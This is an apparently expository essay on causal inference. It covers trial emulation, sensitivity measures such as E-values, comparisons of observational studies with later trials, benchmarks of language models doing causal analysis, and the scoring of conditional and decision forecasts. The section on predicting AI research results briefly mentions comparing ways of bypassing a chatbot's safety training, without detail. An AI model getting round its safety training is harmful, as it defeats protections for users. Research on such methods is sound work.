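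Readers also need to see the protocol. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (Hansford, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 emulations and found that 43% left out at least one key item when describing how they emulated the trial. The TARGET reporting guideline followed in 2025. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) recommends it, but stresses that a valid analysis still depends on credible causal assumptions.

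### Agreement between different designs

If two designs rely on different assumptions and give similar answers, a single violated assumption is less likely to explain both. For example, Coppock and Green (2016), whose data Sawarni and colleagues use in their benchmark, studied whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next. Nobody can randomly assign people to vote, but a campaign can randomly choose who gets a reminder. The reminder is then an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment (here, voting in the first election). If reminders raise turnout by 5 percentage points in November and by 1 point in January, the estimated effect of voting in November on voting in January is 1/5, or 20 points, for people who voted in November because of the reminder.

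Coppock and Green also used regression discontinuity, with the voting age as the cutoff. People who turn 18 just before an election can vote in it, but should otherwise be similar to those who turn 18 just after. With both designs, Coppock and Green found evidence that voting is habit-forming.

The instrument could mislead if people still remembered the November reminder in January. The age comparison could mislead if becoming eligible led people to register and brought them more attention from campaigns, even if they did not vote. Both problems would exaggerate the effect, so the two estimates could agree and still be too large. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the designs measure effects on different people.

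### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for the result. The best-known measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

Take the heart attack records, with their risk ratio of 2, and assume that the drug does nothing. Let a hidden factor be a times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and let it multiply the risk of a heart attack by b. The distortion is greatest if every treated patient has the factor, in which case a share 1/a of the untreated do. If the risk without the factor is r, treated patients have a risk of br, and untreated patients have an average risk of

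(1/a)br + (1 − 1/a)r = r(a + b − 1)/a.

The factor alone therefore produces a risk ratio of ab/(a + b − 1). To summarise the required strength in one number, set a and b both equal to E and the result equal to the observed ratio, RR. This gives E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0, whose larger root is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To explain away the result, at least one of the confounder's two associations, with treatment or with the outcome, must be 3.41 or more. For example, a factor three times as common among treated patients would be enough if it multiplied the risk by four, since (3 × 4)/(3 + 4 − 1) = 2. For a risk ratio below 1, the E-value is calculated from the reciprocal.

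*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) also describes an E-value for the confidence interval, calculated from the limit nearest to 1. If the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.7, this E-value is about 2.37, and a hidden confounder of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

A reader using an E-value has to know how strong the plausible confounders are. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues applied an early version of this argument to smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause that fully explained the link would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. The E-value for a ratio of 9 is about 17.5, and it is hard to think of a confounder that strong.

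Small effects are much more vulnerable to unmeasured confounding. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) reports a mortality ratio of 1.089 between two levels of air pollution, which has an E-value of 1.40. To judge this result, we need to know whether some omitted feature of US counties could have associations of that size with both pollution and mortality after adjustment for the measured characteristics. A low E-value doesn't show that the effect is false, because there may be no such confounder.

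Critics object to reporting E-values routinely. The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it adds no information about the study, and readers may take a large one as proof. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) criticizes some E-value analyses for assuming that the confounder is as strongly associated with the exposure as with the outcome, and that every exposed person has it. These simplifications are reasonable for a worst-case bound, but they can make a result look more fragile than it is. In the frailty example, frailty was three times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones. If every treated patient had been frail, frailty would have had to multiply the risk by four to explain the result. Because only 75% were frail, it had to multiply the risk by five.

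Other problems make results look too robust. The E-value applies to all hidden confounders combined, so several weaker ones can together explain away a result. Two independent factors with associations of 2.2 each could produce a ratio of about 1.42 × 1.42, or 2.0. The E-value also covers only confounding, not other biases. In the immortal-time example, the useless drug's apparent benefit has an E-value of about 6.1, although there is no confounding.

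The G-value is an alternative that covers bias from any source. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes it as the distance from no effect to the nearer limit of the 95% interval. If a drug seems to prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval of 4 to 16, the G-value is 4 deaths per 1,000. Readers still have to judge whether a bias that large is plausible.

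### Language models as causal analysts

Language models now carry out causal analyses, and several teams have tested whether they choose valid designs. Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions with real data from published papers and textbooks. It chose the reference design for 81% of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. In 42 cases it left out control variables that the design needed.

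The 38% understates the model's performance. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, it used the wrong label for the type of average effect, and overall 83% of its estimates fell inside the reference answer's 95% interval. It also treated 24 observational datasets about home visits to infants as randomised trials, without adjusting for any variables. The original programme was a randomised trial, and the usual test version of its data omits some treated families to create confounding, so the model may have been recalling the original trial.

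Models do worse when they have to choose a design from a description of the policy alone. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 74 papers from 2025. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, but no model working alone scored above 0.541 for choosing the type of design. Always answering "difference-in-differences" would have matched 57% of the papers. Some mismatches may not be errors, because the many-analyst studies showed that a published design is only one of several defensible choices.

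Code that runs can still give a wrong answer. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had seven models analyse synthetic datasets with known reference estimates. Of 426 analyses that ran without an error, 15.5% gave no usable estimate or missed the reference by more than half its value. With a 10% tolerance, 27% failed. In a second experiment, nine models first committed to a design and then wrote the code. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15% of attempts with their own designs, and in 51.5% with a reference design and detailed instructions. Most of the remaining failures were programs that did not run. Claude models helped build the references, but the improvement was still 30 percentage points excluding the two Claude models tested.

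Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older model, check whether difference-in-differences papers reported adequate evidence for each of 11 requirements. It caught 8 of 11 planted flaws, compared with 2 for a keyword search. But in a pilot with five real papers, it rated the risk higher than two human annotators had in 25 of the 33 assessments it completed. Its warnings are therefore better used to prompt an expert's review than to reject a study.

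Questions that the data can't answer give the most direct evidence on whether models recognise the assumptions they need. Leban and colleagues gave 12 AI agents invented stories with data. In one story, a subsidy and soil permeability determine whether farmers irrigate a field. Permeability, which nobody measured, also affects erosion. The data therefore don't determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion, and an agent asked for that effect should decline to estimate it. The subsidy could serve as an instrument, but without further assumptions it can at best reveal the effect on fields that farmers irrigated because of the subsidy.

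The agents' most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because of an instrument. Some agents answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. On the exam designed to resemble real studies, GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the pass-or-fail tasks right, compared with 59% to 81% for the others. The agents could read in these stories which confounder was missing, but an analyst could not learn from hospital records that frailty was missing.

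## How observational estimates compared with later randomized trials

A causal estimate can pass every check on existing records and still be wrong. A later randomised trial of the same question can show how trustworthy the original estimate was.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1980s and 1990s, millions of American women took hormones after menopause, partly because observational studies suggested that the hormones protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of these studies, which estimated the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 for women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84) for those taking oestrogen with progestin.

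The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to take either the combination or a placebo. In 2002 it reported a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups have an event during follow-up, so the rate of heart disease was about 29% higher with the combination than with the placebo. The observational estimate had suggested that the treatment reduced heart disease by a third. The two intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the difference.

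Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off. The studies also had a timing problem. *Point*, an article on how epidemiologists choose whom to follow, explains that the trial found a higher risk of heart attack in the first years of use and a lower one afterwards. The observational studies had enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past the years of higher risk.

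Suppose 1,000 women start a drug and 20 have heart attacks in the first year, compared with 10 among 1,000 similar women who don't take it. After that, each group has 10 a year. A trial that follows both groups for all three years finds 40 heart attacks among the women who took the drug and 30 among those who didn't. A study that enrols the survivors a year later and follows them for two years finds 20 in each group, so it misses the harm.

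In 2008 Miguel Hernán and co-authors reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the main cohorts, as if it were a trial, comparing women who had just started the combined therapy with women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Hernán and co-authors concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the gap between the cohort and the trial. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause.

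This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. All four intervals in the reanalysis include 1, so the cohort data alone don't show that the therapy was harmful at first. Hernán and co-authors also knew the trial's result when they chose their design, and we can't know whether they would have made the same choices in 2001.

### Emulating 32 trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, tested the approach on a larger scale. It tried to emulate 32 drug trials, 30 of them finished and two still running, using American insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*).

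The project was designed to give observational research a good chance of matching the trials' results. The researchers chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main entry criteria were measurable in claims data, and whose important confounders they could balance. They also required each database study to have at least as much statistical power as the trial. They compared new users of each drug, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered a full protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

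The table gives hazard ratios for six of the trials. The first three emulations met all of the project's criteria for agreement, and the last two met none.

| Trial and subject | Trial result | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER, diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT, osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| RECORD1, blood clots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| SAVOR-TIMI, diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
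| PARADIGM-HF, heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT, lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment can bring an observational estimate much closer to the trial's, as it did for LEADER and HORIZON-PFT. But it moved the heart failure estimate further from the trial's, and in the lung disease study, a treatment that reduced flare-ups still appeared to increase them after adjustment.

Wang and Schneeweiss measured agreement in several ways. The correlation between the trials' and the emulations' estimates was 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.91. In 75% of the pairs, the two studies agreed on statistical significance, although this includes 19% that agreed only under a looser rule for trials designed to show that a drug was no worse than another. In 66%, the database estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval. In 75%, the standardised difference

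z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database)

was between −1.96 and 1.96, where each θ is an estimate (usually the logarithm of a hazard ratio) and each σ is its standard error.

If a database study had no bias and was exactly as precise as the trial, its estimate would fall within the trial's interval about 83% of the time, and z would fall within its limits 95% of the time, so these were the highest rates to expect. Trials of the same drug can also give different results. Two sister trials of one blood thinner, both on the project's list, had hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, though with wide intervals.

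At the other extreme, we can ask how well somebody would have done without any data. Thirty-one of the trials reported a ratio. A forecaster who guessed 0.85 for every one of them would have landed inside the trial's interval 20 times, exactly as often as the database studies did. I chose that number

 with the benefit of hindsight, but 0.90 would have done almost as well, with 19. Landing inside the interval is therefore weak evidence of skill. The correlation is better evidence, because a constant guess can't tell large effects from small ones. However, it depends heavily on a few trials with unusual results: removing one or two possible outliers gave values between 0.44 and 0.86. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias, since estimates that were all twice the true ratio would correlate perfectly with it.

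In RCT-DUPLICATE, one of the earlier checks, the negative control, did little to show which emulations would agree with their trials. For most trials, the researchers ran negative controls or similar tests on outcomes that the drug was known to change, and 29 of the 35 came out as expected. Wang and Schneeweiss say that five of the six emulations with a failed control still agreed well with their trials. Of the five emulations with a standardised difference beyond 3 in either direction, four had passed their control checks, including the lung disease study in the table.

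### Close emulations and the problem with hindsight

Some of the disagreements may have occurred because the trial and the observational study measured different effects. In several lung disease trials, patients had to stop their usual medicines at the start, which can cause short-term flare-ups. Doctors rarely do this in ordinary practice, so studies based on insurance claims can't reproduce it. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where claims don't record which drugs patients receive.

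Wang and Schneeweiss therefore split the pairs according to how closely the emulation matched the trial's design.

| | 16 close emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on significance | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference within limits | 88% | 69% |

Thirty pairs had a single combined database result. The estimate fell inside the trial's interval in 21 of them, 14 of which were close emulations, and outside it in nine, two of which were close. The likelihood ratio for a close emulation is (14/21)/(2/9), or 3, so learning that an emulation was close would triple the odds that its estimate fell inside the trial's interval.

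But that ratio can't be applied unchanged to a new study. Wang and Schneeweiss devised the split after seeing where the emulations had run into problems, and with 32 pairs and many possible criteria, some split would probably have looked good by chance. They also did not count an emulation as close if the drug's effect was delayed, which they judged from the trials' published graphs, so this criterion can't be checked before a trial's results are out. The other criteria, such as whether patients must stop their medicines, are usually in the trial's protocol, so a split based on those alone could serve as a check if it held up on new trials.

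*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of whether matching the design matters. Across 106 pairs from 49 studies, the correlation was 0.58. Among the 62 pairs that met the criteria for a close emulation, it was 0.83. This supports the idea that matching matters, but 29 of the 106 pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE, so the data aren't entirely new.

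The more detailed findings were less well supported. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, an exploratory analysis of the RCT-DUPLICATE data, Heyard and co-authors had found that three design differences explained a substantial part of the disagreement: starting treatment in hospital, stopping existing medicines, and delayed effects. But across the 106 pairs, stopping medicines had no measurable association with disagreement. The final statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation, so an emulation's recorded features are a poor guide to how far it was from its trial.

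### Less carefully chosen comparisons

Researchers often have to use data that nobody selected for their particular question. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the survival results of 141 cancer trials cited in treatment guidelines, using a large American registry. Depending on the statistical method, 56% to 70% of the registry's hazard ratios fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. The top of that range is slightly higher than RCT-DUPLICATE's 66% on the same measure.

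The correlations, however, were only 0.17 to 0.26. The cancer trials were small, with a median of 396 patients, so their confidence intervals were often wide and registry estimates could easily fall inside them. Noise in small trials also lowers the correlation, which explains some of the contrast with RCT-DUPLICATE. But the registry also lacked information that doctors use to choose treatments, such as how well a patient could carry out daily activities, and adjustment improved the results only modestly.

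Ninety-two of the trials found no significant difference in survival, but for 57 of them, the registry analysis that adjusted for several variables at once found a significant difference. The registry analyses had a median of 6,543 patients, so they could detect smaller effects than the trials could, but smaller biases could also produce significant results. None of the trial features that Kumar and colleagues tested, including the type of tumour and the kind of treatment, predicted whether the registry and trial results would agree.

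### Why small average differences are not reassuring

Observational estimates look much closer to trial results in reviews that average over many comparisons. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, combined 34 earlier reviews for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. On average, the effect found in trials was 1.08 times the effect found in observational studies, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.15. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the ratios varied a lot between reviews.

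An average ratio near 1 can hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose an observational study finds that a drug halves the risk of death, and a trial finds no effect. The ratio of the trial estimate to the observational estimate is then 2. For another drug, the observational study finds no effect and the trial finds that it halves the risk, so the ratio is 0.5. The average of the two ratios is exactly 1 on the logarithmic scale that these reviews use, although both observational studies were badly wrong.

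Nutrition trials and cohort studies can agree on average but differ widely in individual pairs. In *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, the average ratio between trial and cohort estimates was 1.00 across 54 pairs, but the 95% prediction interval, the likely range for a new pair, ran from 0.64 to 1.56. If a new cohort study found a risk ratio of 0.80, a trial could plausibly find anything from 0.51, a very large benefit, to 1.25, a considerable harm.

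Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, found a similar pattern in 346 questions about drugs. They found no clear bias on average, but in 35% of the questions the odds ratio from one type of study was at least twice that from the other. The nonrandomised studies were much more favourable to the drug in 65 questions, and the randomised trials were much more favourable in 56. The two types of study led to different statistical conclusions in 37.6% of the questions.

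Chance accounts for part of the disagreement, because many of the questions had only a few small studies. The two types of study differed by more than chance would explain in 15.6% of the questions, compared with about 5% expected if both were measuring the same effects. In only four of the 346 questions did one type find a significant benefit and the other a significant harm. The sample also included experiments without proper randomisation, which disagreed with the trials more often than purely observational studies did.

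Publication order may also matter. Lars Hemkens and co-authors (2016) looked only at observational studies published before the corresponding trials, the kind of evidence available to someone deciding whether to act early. Across 16 comparisons, the odds ratios for death were on average 1.31 times as high in the trials as in the observational studies, which had made the treatments look more beneficial. If that ratio applied to a drug with an observational odds ratio of 0.75, a trial would find about 0.98, which is almost no benefit.

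Jessica Franklin and co-authors objected in 2017 that the method of calculation alone could produce the ratio of 1.31. Hemkens and co-authors had reversed some comparisons so that every observational estimate favoured the treatment. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and a noisy study happens to favour one of them. A later trial will usually find a smaller difference, even if neither study is biased. With a different rule for the direction of each comparison, Franklin and co-authors got a ratio of 0.98. They were right that 1.31 doesn't measure the bias of observational research. But people tend to act on whichever treatment looks better, so they should still expect its advantage to shrink in a later trial.

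### Predictions made before the trial reported

Nearly all of these emulations were done after the trial's result was published. A researcher who knows that result may unintentionally prefer designs that reproduce it, a problem similar to leakage in a backtest. A registered protocol prevents changes after the researcher sees the database result, but the researcher can still be influenced by the trial's result when writing the protocol. Only 17 of the 49 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had even a publicly available protocol.

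The two trials that were still running when RCT-DUPLICATE emulated them avoid this problem. One was CAROLINA, which compared the diabetes drugs linagliptin and glimepiride. The database study predicted a hazard ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.05) for major cardiovascular events, and the trial found 0.98 (interval 0.84 to 1.14). The *Portuguese-Brazilian evidence-based guideline on the management of hyperglycemia in type 2 diabetes* reports that 356 of 3,023 patients on linagliptin had an event, compared with 362 of 3,010 on glimepiride.

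The prediction was successful, since it correctly implied that linagliptin was no worse. But it was not a hard test, because a prediction of no difference, a ratio of 1.00, would have been closer to the trial's result.

The other trial, PRONOUNCE, compared two hormone treatments for prostate cancer. The database study predicted a hazard ratio of 1.35 for cardiovascular events, and the trial found 1.28. But the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any reasonable prediction would have counted as agreeing with it.

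Wang and Schneeweiss had begun predicting seven ongoing trials, but only these two had finished when they published. Another team had emulated two trials that were still running, as Wallach, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Assessing the use of observational methods and real-world data*. So few predictions can't establish a success rate. Even if two out of two succeed, the true rate could well be below 50%. Researchers could easily collect more predictions, because trial registries list thousands of studies long before their results appear. A team could publish its prediction for each suitable one.

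### Job training and advertising

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde made the same kind of comparison using an American programme from the 1970s that had randomly offered work experience to people with poor job prospects. In the experiment, the programme raised men's annual earnings by about $890. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys. Before any adjustment for differences between the groups, the programme appeared to reduce earnings by about $8,900 or $15,600, depending on the survey, because most of the surveyed men had steadier jobs.

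Standard statistical adjustments removed much of this error but gave widely varying answers. LaLonde and the researchers who revisited his work all knew the experimental result they were trying to match. He found that estimates could pass the usual specification tests and still miss that result. James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that using these tests better, including placebo tests on earlier earnings, would have ruled out the estimates that were furthest off. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result by matching men on their probability of taking part, but Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that this success depended heavily on which participants they included.

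Advertising provides a much larger set of comparisons. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer analysed 663 Facebook experiments that randomised which users could see a campaign's advertisements. They then tried to estimate the same effects without the randomisation, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes at the end of a customer's path, such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments and 24% according to the better of the two observational methods. For outcomes at the start of the path, the figures were 29% and 83%.

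Facebook's software shows advertisements to people who are likely to respond, and its predictions use information that is hard to reconstruct afterwards. As a result, most of the errors are in the same direction, unlike those in the medical reviews. A company could therefore estimate the usual exaggeration and subtract it, but only if it had already run many experiments.

### Language models that predict experiments

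A language model can predict an experiment's result from a description, without any data on the people involved. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and co-authors tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They gave the model the texts participants had read and asked it how people would respond. They took the difference between its predictions for two texts as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85.

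GPT-4's training data might have included some of these experiments. But the correlation was 0.90 for studies unpublished at its training cutoff, so memorization doesn't seem to explain the result. GPT-4 predicted the ranking of the effects more accurately than their sizes, which it overestimated by nearly double on average. It also did considerably worse on a separate set of very large experiments, some of which measured everyday behavior. Predicting how people answer a question just after reading a paragraph is probably easier than predicting whether a reminder gets them to visit a clinic.

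Jiaxin Wen and co-authors (2025) tested predictions of AI research results. Given two competing ideas, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safety training, a model predicted which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The test used 1,585 pairs from papers published after the base model's training cutoff. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on earlier results and that could look up related papers was right 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, without the special training, did no better than chance.

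The trained system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%, lower than its accuracy on published ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a laboratory deciding which experiment to run next, because published papers leave out many ideas that failed and may describe a winning method in ways that reveal that it won.

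## Scoring forecasts whose condition may never occur

An experiment can test predictions about what happens both with and without a treatment. A government that passes a stimulus package finds out only what happens with the package, so forecasts about it are harder to score. The right score also depends on which question the forecaster is answering.

### "If we adopt it" and "because we adopt it"

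Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or sound, and the government knows which but the forecaster does not.

| Economy | Chance that the government passes the package | Chance of recession with it | Chance of recession without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Sound | 20% | 10% | 10% |

A conditional forecast gives the chance of a recession in the cases where the government passes the package. The economy is weak in 80% of those cases. The chance of a recession is 40% in a weak economy and 10% otherwise, so the forecast is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The same calculation for the cases without the package gives 18%. Both forecasts are correct, but they make the package look harmful even though it never raises the risk. This happens because the government mostly passes the package when the economy is weak.

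An interventional forecast gives the chance of a recession if the government passed the package regardless of the state of the economy. The chance is 25% with the package and 30% without it, so the package reduces the risk by 5 percentage points. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(recession | package) and the interventional probability as P(recession | do(package)).

A counterfactual forecast estimates what would have happened if a past choice had been different. Suppose the government passed the package and no recession followed. The probability that there would have been a recession without the package is 12% if the package never causes a recession, but 39% if the outcomes with and without it are unrelated once we know the state of the economy. Even with a randomised trial, we could not tell which assumption is right, because we never see both outcomes for the same economy.

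### Voiding the question

The usual way to score a conditional forecast is to void the question if the condition fails. Forecasters then get no score, and bettors get their money back. In *Conditional Markets* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson shows how traders can build such a bet from ordinary ones. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the US moves troops costs 20 cents, and another that pays $1 only if a war also follows costs 6 cents. The prices imply a 30% chance of war if the troops move.

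Voiding a forecast when its condition doesn't occur multiplies the expected Brier score by the chance that the condition occurs. If the forecast cannot affect that chance, the forecaster still does best by reporting the probability it assigns to the outcome given the condition. In the stimulus example, this method rewards answering 34%, not 25%.

Bettors also have little reason to forecast carefully when a condition is unlikely. Suppose a condition has a 2% chance of occurring, and a bettor pays 50 cents for a ticket that is worth 80 cents if the condition occurs and is refunded if it doesn't. The expected gain is 2% of 30 cents, which is 0.6 cents, or 1.2% of the stake. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the forecasting site, points out that bettors compare such gains with the interest on a savings account.

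### How far coherence helps

A coherence check can test a conditional forecast without waiting for the condition. If the outcome has probability b and the condition has probability a, the conditional forecast must lie between

max(0, (a + b − 1)/a) and min(1, b/a).

If the outcome has a probability of 0.3 and the condition has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the outcome given the condition must be between 0.125 and 0.375, so the check would reject a forecast of 0.5. But if the condition has a probability of only 0.02, the limits are 0 and 1, and the check accepts any forecast. It can still limit the forecast for the outcome if the condition fails, which must be between about 0.286 and 0.306.

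A real example comes from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), a blog post by a company that makes an AI forecaster. The author asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single event. The model gave 62% if Congress paused the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that Congress would probably act so quickly only after a shock. Together, these forecasts give an overall chance of 8.8%. Changing the 62% to 8% would lower that only to 8.0%, so comparing the forecasts with an overall estimate would hardly help to show whether 62% or 8% was right.

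A correct answer to the causal question can fail a coherence check. In the stimulus example, the government passes the package half the time and the overall chance of a recession is 26%. The conditional forecasts, 34% and 18%, average to 26% and pass the check for total probability, while the interventional forecasts, 25% and 30%, average to 27.5% and fail it. A checker needs to know which question the forecaster was answering before treating the failure as an error.

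### When the forecast guides the choice

Hanson proposed using conditional markets to make decisions. A decision maker opens one market for each option, compares the forecasts, picks the option with the best forecast and voids the other markets. The forecasts then affect which option is chosen, so voiding markets no longer guarantees honest forecasts.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets put the chance of finishing a project on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70%. The manager pays experts for improving the forecasts, but can score only the forecast for the developer who gets the job.

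If the expert honestly raises the forecast for A to 70%, the manager hires B and voids the market for A. The expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. But if the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 65%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast from 60% to 70%. The expert loses nothing on the false forecast for B, because the manager voids that market. The project then has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

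A similar problem can arise with only one forecaster and no earlier prices to improve. Suppose two options have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and the decision maker picks whichever gets the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first option. By claiming that the first option has only a 20% chance, the forecaster can steer the choice to the second and expect a better score of about 0.19. Accurate forecasts get better expected Brier scores when the outcome is nearly certain, even if that outcome is bad.

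### Random choices and weighted scores

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being the one chosen, and to divide the score by that chance. Let dₐ be the probability of choosing option a, and let Sₐ(pₐ) be the ordinary score that an expert expects from reporting pₐ if the manager chooses that option. The expected payment is

Σ dₐ × Sₐ(pₐ)/dₐ = Σ Sₐ(pₐ).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert cannot gain by making one option more likely to be chosen. The expert's expected score is then the sum of the scores they would expect if the manager could observe the outcome of every option. Honest answers maximise this sum under any proper scoring rule.

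In the developer example, suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 90% and the other developer with probability 10%. Correcting A from 60% to 70% improves the expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01, and falsely lowering B from 80% to 65% worsens it by 0.15² = 0.0225. The expected rewards are:

| | Honest about B | False about B |
|---|---|---|
| Score not divided | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.007 |
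| Score divided by the probability | 0.01 | 0.01 − 0.0225 = −0.0125 |

Randomising is necessary but not sufficient, since lying still earns the expert more in the first row. Chen and colleagues proved that no payment rule can strictly reward honesty about every option if the decision maker might give one of them no chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so the payment cannot give both of them a reason to report what they believe.

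The remedy is expensive. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, its payment is divided by 0.01, so a correction normally worth $50 costs the manager $5,000. If ordinary payments can reach $100 for each option and the manager has $2,000, every option needs at least a 5% chance. That is impossible with more than 20 options, because the chances would add up to more than 100%.

The manager must also be willing to hire the worse developer sometimes. Chen and colleagues concede that this is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers. A government would find it even harder to justify passing a law because of a random draw. Experts who dislike risk may also refuse a small chance of a very large gain or loss. The guarantee covers each report separately, so someone who trades repeatedly could still mislead other traders and later profit from their mistakes. Reciprocal scoring avoids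 random choices by comparing forecasters with one another, but it doesn't test their forecasts against an outcome.

### Paying for good advice

A manager who only needs to know whom to hire can use a simpler scheme. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) show that when an expert recommends one option and predicts how it will turn out, the manager can reward honest advice by giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

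Suppose the manager offers 100 tickets, priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. Each pays $1 if the chosen developer finishes on time. An expert who thinks B has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and A a 70% chance, can recommend B, buy the tickets priced up to 80 cents and expect a profit of $31.60. Recommending A and buying the tickets priced up to 70 cents would give an expected profit of only $24.15. The expert therefore recommends B, and the manager can infer the 80% estimate from the number of tickets bought.

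But this scheme reveals nothing about A. And when there are more than two outcomes, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the best option and its expected value. For example, one project may be certain to earn $1 million, while another is equally likely to earn nothing or $2 million. Their shares are worth the same on average, so the expert has no reason to reveal which kind of project it is. Paying the expert for getting the risk right would tempt them to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. With several experts, the manager also has to stop them from betting against the project, since they could then profit from its failure.

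### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome so strongly that no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified COVID-19 example. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and there are many cases. Every forecast is therefore wrong. This is an extreme version of the difficulty with Report 9, whose forecast of half a million deaths assumed that nobody would react.

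Forecasting each policy separately solves this problem. The forecast "few cases with distancing and many without" is correct whichever policy the government chooses. This approach works if the forecast affects cases only through the policy, and nothing else influences both the policy and the cases. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home before the government acts, the number of cases under each policy can still depend on the forecast.

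Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules such as the Brier score may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues proved that no such rule rewards correct forecasts for every way a forecast might influence the choice. For example, if a government responds to accurate forecasts by choosing a policy with unpredictable results, and to inaccurate ones by choosing a policy with predictable results, a forecaster who wants a good score would give an inaccurate forecast. Dividing the score by the probability of the choice avoids the impossibility result, because the score then uses information that ordinary scoring rules ignore.

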